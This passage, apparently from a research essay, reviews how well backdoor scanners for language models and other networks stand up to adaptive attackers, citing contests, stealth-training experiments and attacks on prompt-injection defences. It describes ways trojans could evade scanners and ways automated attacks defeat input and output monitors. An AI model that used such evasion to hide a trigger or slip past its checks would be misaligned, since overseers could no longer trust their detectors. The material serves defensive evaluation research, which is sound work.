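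They did not test an adaptive attacker, but they suggest that one could train the trojan to ignore near misses of its trigger, because their scanner can succeed with only part of the trigger. This alone might not be enough to evade the scanner, because its best candidate matched the trigger exactly in 25 of the 41 models, and a trojan trained this way would still respond to an exact match.

An attacker would gain more by stopping the model from repeating its poisoned examples, and some triggers may do this without extra effort. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the scanner's first step on a trojan that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the trojan, and that text would not have triggered it. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, by contrast, the trigger appeared in an average of 42%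 to 95% of generated texts, depending on the model and the task. The Harry Potter test used one simple sampling setting and short texts, not the full scanner. Still, a difference this large suggests that the method depends on a trigger with fixed wording.

### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

Hughes and colleagues built a much more varied collection of about 800 trojaned models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some trojans stop the model from refusing harmful requests, some make it label unsafe messages as safe, and others make its tone negative, either in general or towards one person. In their tests, the model's owner can read the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no clean version of the model.

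Three methods that use gradients to search for triggers never found the planted one. Instead, they found jailbreaks, inputs that make a model misbehave whether or not it contains a trojan.

Hughes and colleagues got better results with a simpler method. They took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list, and measured how often each candidate caused the unwanted behaviour. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and trojan, and in the top three in 17. Because they had put the trigger on the list, these results measure only how well the method recognises a trigger it is given. To search for an unknown trigger, a model's owner could test every token in the vocabulary, but there are too many possible phrases to test them all.

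Some of the failures came from models that misbehaved on almost any input. In one model that classified messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens flipped the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another model, which had learned to stop refusing requests, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that such a model is suspicious in itself. An owner could reasonably reject it without having shown that anyone planted a trojan.

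One method separates triggers from jailbreaks by measuring how strongly small changes to an input affect the link between the model's weights and the behaviour in question. Planted triggers usually weakened this link much more than other tokens that caused the same behaviour, so the measure removed most of the false candidates. The method needs a list of candidate triggers, and nobody has shown that it works when an attacker trains against it.

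Hughes and colleagues tried a form of stealth training that resembles the evasive method of 2022. It keeps a model's outputs and internal activity on ordinary inputs close to those of the original model. Trojans that made the tone negative still worked about 68% of the time, excluding the 8-billion-parameter models, whose general abilities were ruined by the training. Trojans that stop refusals worked only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% without the stealth training. Stealth training can therefore make a trojan much less effective, at least with these training settings. The experiment measured how often the trojans worked and how the training affected the models' abilities, but not whether it made the trojans harder to detect.

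## Contests and evaluations in which attackers may reply

Few scanners for language models have been tested against an attacker trying to evade them. In those tests, the attackers were often the people who built the scanner, as with BAIT, and they have mixed incentives when they try to break their own work. A contest can instead have rivals who want to win attack the scanner, but this works only if the schedule lets them act after the detectors are final.

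### Who commits first

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences against adversarial examples, defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence "has been completely specified". If the defenders then change the defence, the attacker must be allowed to adapt to the new version. What a contest measures therefore depends on which side commits first and whether the other side may respond.

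| Format | Example | Commits first | May answer | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' fixed attacks | TrojAI's rounds | Organisers, with their trojans | Defenders | Leaderboard score |
| Attackers facing known detectors | Evasive track, 2022 | Organisers, with their choice of detectors | Attackers | Fixed-detector floor, or retrained floor for MNTD |
| Detectors facing the winning attack | Final Round, 2022 | Both sides | Neither | Leaderboard score for a single attack |
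| Attackers facing the detectors just submitted | Microsoft's malware contest, 2020 | Defenders | Attackers | Fixed-detector floor |

In the 2022 Final Round, attackers and defenders were not supposed to respond to each other. The evasive track did let attackers respond, but only to detectors the organisers had chosen, rather than the best that rival teams could build. Only the last format sets attackers against new detectors built by people trying to win.

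### Microsoft's malware contest of 2020

Microsoft's contest was about malicious Windows programs, not trojans in neural networks. *Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes it from the winning defenders' point of view.

Defenders went first. To qualify, a detector had to wrongly flag at most 1% of clean programs, catch at least 90% of ordinary malware, and answer within five seconds. The organisers checked this on files the entrants had never seen. Without the false-positive limit, a team could have won by flagging every file. The minimum attack success rate τ in a trojan contest similarly rules out trivial wins by attackers.

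Attackers then received 50 malware samples. They had to alter each one so that the detectors classified it as clean but it still did what it was written to do. They could send files to the detectors, which returned only a yes or no for each file.

Five attackers tried to evade three detectors. The winning detector, PEberus, combined several classifiers with some simple checks and flagged a file if any of them did. Of the attackers' validated samples, 23% evaded PEberus, 58% evaded the team needforspeed's detector, and 94% evaded the organisers' baseline.

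The 23% is an average over attackers of very different ability. One attacker got 18% of the files past PEberus, another got none, and needforspeed, which had also entered the contest as an attacker, got all 50 through. The fixed-detector floor depends on the best attack, which PEberus never caught. Because the test used only 50 samples, PEberus's true detection rate against needforspeed's method could still be as high as about 6%.

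The percentages also depend on which detectors took part, because the organisers validated a sample only if it evaded at least one of them. Out of every 100 validated samples, 23 evaded PEberus and 58 evaded needforspeed's detector, so between 58 and 81 evaded at least one of the two. If the weak baseline had not been in the contest, only those 58 to 81 samples would have been validated, and the same attacks on PEberus would have produced an evasion rate between 28% and 40% instead of 23%.

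PEberus failed because it inspected files without running them, and needforspeed had hidden the malicious content from that kind of inspection. Quiring and colleagues chose not to run the files because of the contest's five-second limit, so the rules contributed to this weakness. A user who could wait longer might avoid it.

### Yes-or-no answers and full knowledge

The needforspeed team made only 741 queries, about 15 per sample. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so the team can't have learned much about the detectors from the answers alone. It had first tested its files on its own models, and it used the contest's detectors mainly to confirm what it had found.

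An attacker with a full copy of a detector can adapt to it in private without querying the defender, as Xu and colleagues' attacker did with MNTD. One part of PEberus stored the files it had flagged and raised an alarm when a later file looked similar. This helps against an attacker who keeps sending variations, but not against one who experiments on a private copy.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) give a rough idea of how much it helps an attacker to know the defence. They attacked a defence against prompt injection, in which text from a third party hijacks a language model. Their automated search succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about the defence, and in 95% with full information about its design and code.

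The lowest score an attacker can force on a fixed detector is the same whether they can only query the detector or have a copy of it, but how close they get to that score depends on what they know about the detector. A detector that does well in a query-only contest may do much worse against someone who has downloaded it.

### Trojan contests from 2023 to 2026

None of the main trojan contests of these years let attackers adapt their trojans to the submitted detectors. In nearly all of them, the organisers planted the trojans and the entrants only defended.

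The European Space Agency's 2025 contest drew 217 teams. According to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, entrants received 45 models that forecast spacecraft data, 44 of which contained a trigger. They had to reconstruct each trigger, a short signal that the model would repeat in its forecast. The winner's average error was 4.4% of the trigger's range, compared with 15.0% for the organisers' adaptation of Neural Cleanse and 17.3% for an entry of all zeros.

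The winner's search started from 35 simple shapes, on the assumption that a person had designed the triggers. This was a sensible way to win, but an attacker who could respond to this search would have stopped using simple shapes. The organisers had also tried to avoid triggers that are hard to locate precisely in time, which such an attacker might prefer. The winner did reconstruct an irregular, randomly generated trigger quite closely, so the method did not depend entirely on guessing which shapes the organisers would choose. The organisers describe the contest as a test of a single attack scenario.

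The results of a 2024 contest on language models also depended on its set-up. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five models trained from the same base, each with a different trigger that stops it from refusing harmful requests. Twelve teams submitted triggers, and the organisers measured how harmful the models' answers became. On a scale where answers without a trigger score 0% and answers with the planted triggers score 100%, the top two teams reached 91% and 84%. Both had compared the five models to find the tokens whose internal representations had changed most. The third team did not compare the models and reached 65%. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a real owner is unlikely to have such a set of models.

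Other contests kept to the same order of play:

- In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the organisers fixed the triggers in advance. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) found that recovering these exact triggers was much harder than finding other prompts with the same effect.
- *MLRC-Bench* (2025) describes a contest on models that write code. Entrants practised on five known triggers and then searched for tens of secret ones.
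- *No Trust Issues Here* (2025) describes a detection task in the Rayan AI Contest, where entrants had the suspect model and a small clean sample, equal to 1% of the training data.
- The 2026 Anti-BAD Challenge asked entrants to suppress trojans instead of detecting them. It released new models for the test phase, according to the challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios*, but the organisers had made those too.

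Even a fixed attack can be too hard for every participant. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find the triggers in three very large language models. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by tushard, relays the firm's update that three people fully solved the first model and nobody solved the other two. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one participant made no progress with prompts and internal activity, then solved the first model on the last day by comparing its weights with those of the public model it came from.

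One organiser did act as an attacker who knows the available detectors. In July 2026 Vulcora offered a reward for finding the trigger in one of seven small language models. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* reports that Vulcora first ran published scanners on the models, and that every scanner able to run on a language model missed the trojan. This is weak evidence about the scanners, because there was one undisclosed trojan and the company that made it ran the tests. Vulcora also published a cryptographic commitment to the answer before the contest started, so that anyone could later check that it had not changed the trigger. Other contests could use such commitments to prove which side committed first.

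Most of these contests scored entrants on reconstructing or removing triggers, so they give no AUROC. Their average scores over the organisers' trojans are still equivalent to a leaderboard score, and none of them estimates either floor for the entrants' methods.

### Repeated rounds in other fields

Organisers have shown that contests in which attackers may reply are practical for other kinds of attack. In Amazon's 2025 tournaments, which Sahai, Goyal and colleagues describe in *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, five teams built automated attackers and five built safe coding assistants. Each attacker had 200 scored conversations with each assistant per tournament, and both sides could revise their systems between tournaments. From the second tournament on, each attacker first had 200 unscored conversations with each assistant to look for weaknesses. Teams could not change their systems by hand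 between the unscored and scored conversations, but an attacking system could adapt automatically.

The rules penalised assistants that became less useful and attackers that repeated themselves. But the ranking averaged each assistant's results over all five attackers, as Microsoft's ranking had in 2020. The organisers also shuffled the teams' identities in each tournament to favour methods that worked broadly over ones that exploited a particular opponent. That is reasonable for a contest, but it makes the result a poorer estimate of the fixed-detector floor, which depends on exploiting a particular opponent.

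### Adaptive tests of other defences

Outside contests, researchers have attacked published defences most thoroughly in work on adversarial examples. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they selected from leading machine-learning conferences. The creators of almost all thirteen had already run adaptive attacks, but they had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without considering how to change it for theirs.

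Tramèr and colleagues used existing techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those the defences' creators had tried. But no single attack would have worked on every defence, so they conclude that this kind of test cannot be automated. Their result is a reason to discount adaptive tests by a detector's own creators, including those of MNTD and BAIT, unless outsiders have also attacked the detector.

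Five years later, Nasr and colleagues did much the same for language models. They attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Against one defence, the success rate rose from 2% with a fixed set of attacks to 96% with theirs.

Four of the 12 were detectors that screen a model's inputs or outputs, which makes them the most similar to a trojan detector. The automated attack beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. In a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the more than 500 participants in a public contest collectively succeeded in all of them.

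Some defences have held up. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes adversarial training as robust in practice, but it scales poorly to large models, doesn't protect against other types of attack and loses some accuracy on ordinary inputs. Randomised smoothing provides a mathematical guarantee of robustness, but usually only against changes too small for a person to notice.

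### What carries over to trojans

Nasr and colleagues list trojan defences among those that stronger attacks have regularly broken, and the early defeats of MNTD and Neural Cleanse fit that pattern. But an attacker who plants a trojan has to train a model and release it before the buyer scans it, so they can't try again a second after failing, as an attacker who writes prompts can.

This means trial and error takes a lot of processor time. The Jane Street organisers apparently spent 20,000 hours of it on their three models, according to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon. At about 6,700 hours per model, making a new model for each of 741 attempts, the number of queries needforspeed made, would take almost five million hours. The actual total would be lower, since an attacker could keep adjusting one trojaned model, and the processor time hardly matters for small networks.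 Sahabandu's 20 rounds against MNTD took 67 hours.

The attacker also can't withdraw a released model, and its owners may scan it again with newer detectors. If five new detectors appear and each has an independent 20% chance of catching the trojan, the trojan would evade all five only 33% of the time. That chance would be higher if the detectors looked for similar traces, because they would make similar mistakes.

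Neither obstacle protects a scanner that the attacker can download before releasing the model. The attacker can train and test against it as often as the budget allows, and release only a model that passes. When owners keep using a public scanner unchanged, the attacker does move second, and the results from other fields are a fair warning. They are much weaker evidence about a detector built after the model is released.

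A trojan contest could follow the format of the 2020 malware contest if it used small networks. Teams would submit detectors, the organisers would freeze them, and attackers would then train trojaned networks to evade them. This would finally show how well detectors that examine weights work against attackers who have prepared for them. The limit on false positives would be harder to enforce than it was for malware, because clean models are much scarcer than clean programs. With 200 clean models, as in the 2022 evasive track, a 1% limit allows two false alarms, and a detector with a true false positive rate of 2% would still pass nearly a quarter of the time.

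### The case for fixed attacks

Fixed attacks make detectors comparable because every detector faces the same models. When attackers may reply, a detector's score also depends on who attacked it and how hard they tried. Nasr and colleagues chose a suitable attack for each defence and warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defences. In Microsoft's contest, PEberus would have looked far stronger if needforspeed had not competed.

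Contests with a fixed set of trojaned models are also cheaper to run, because organisers can train the models once and let people use them for years. The European Space Agency, for example, still accepts late entries. If attacks respond to the detector, organisers need new ones for each detector. Amazon had to limit the number of conversations partly because human experts needed time and money to judge them.

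Many attackers may know nothing about the detector. Quiring and colleagues observed that most attackers in 2020 did not seem to have machine learning in mind, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. A leaderboard score may be a good guide to how well a detector finds trojans planted using a standard method, if the organisers used similar methods.

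How much weight the leaderboard deserves then depends on how many attackers adapt. If a share a of trojans comes from attackers who reach the fixed-detector floor, and the rest resemble the organisers' trojans, the expected AUROC is

(1 − a) · leaderboard score + a · fixed-detector floor.

X, Y and Z, the three invented detectors from the first section, scored 97%, 88% and 78% on the leaderboard and had floors of 40%, 65% and 72%. X is the best choice if fewer than about 26% of trojans are adaptive, Y is best from there to about 59%, and Z is best above that. A buyer who expects mostly careless attackers would therefore be right to choose X, despite its poor floor.

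However, nobody has good data on the share a, and counting trojans may be the wrong way to estimate it, because an attacker who studies a detector probably has a more valuable target. If adaptive attackers plant 10% of trojans but each of theirs does ten times as much damage as any other trojan, they account for 53% of the expected harm, and Y becomes the better choice.
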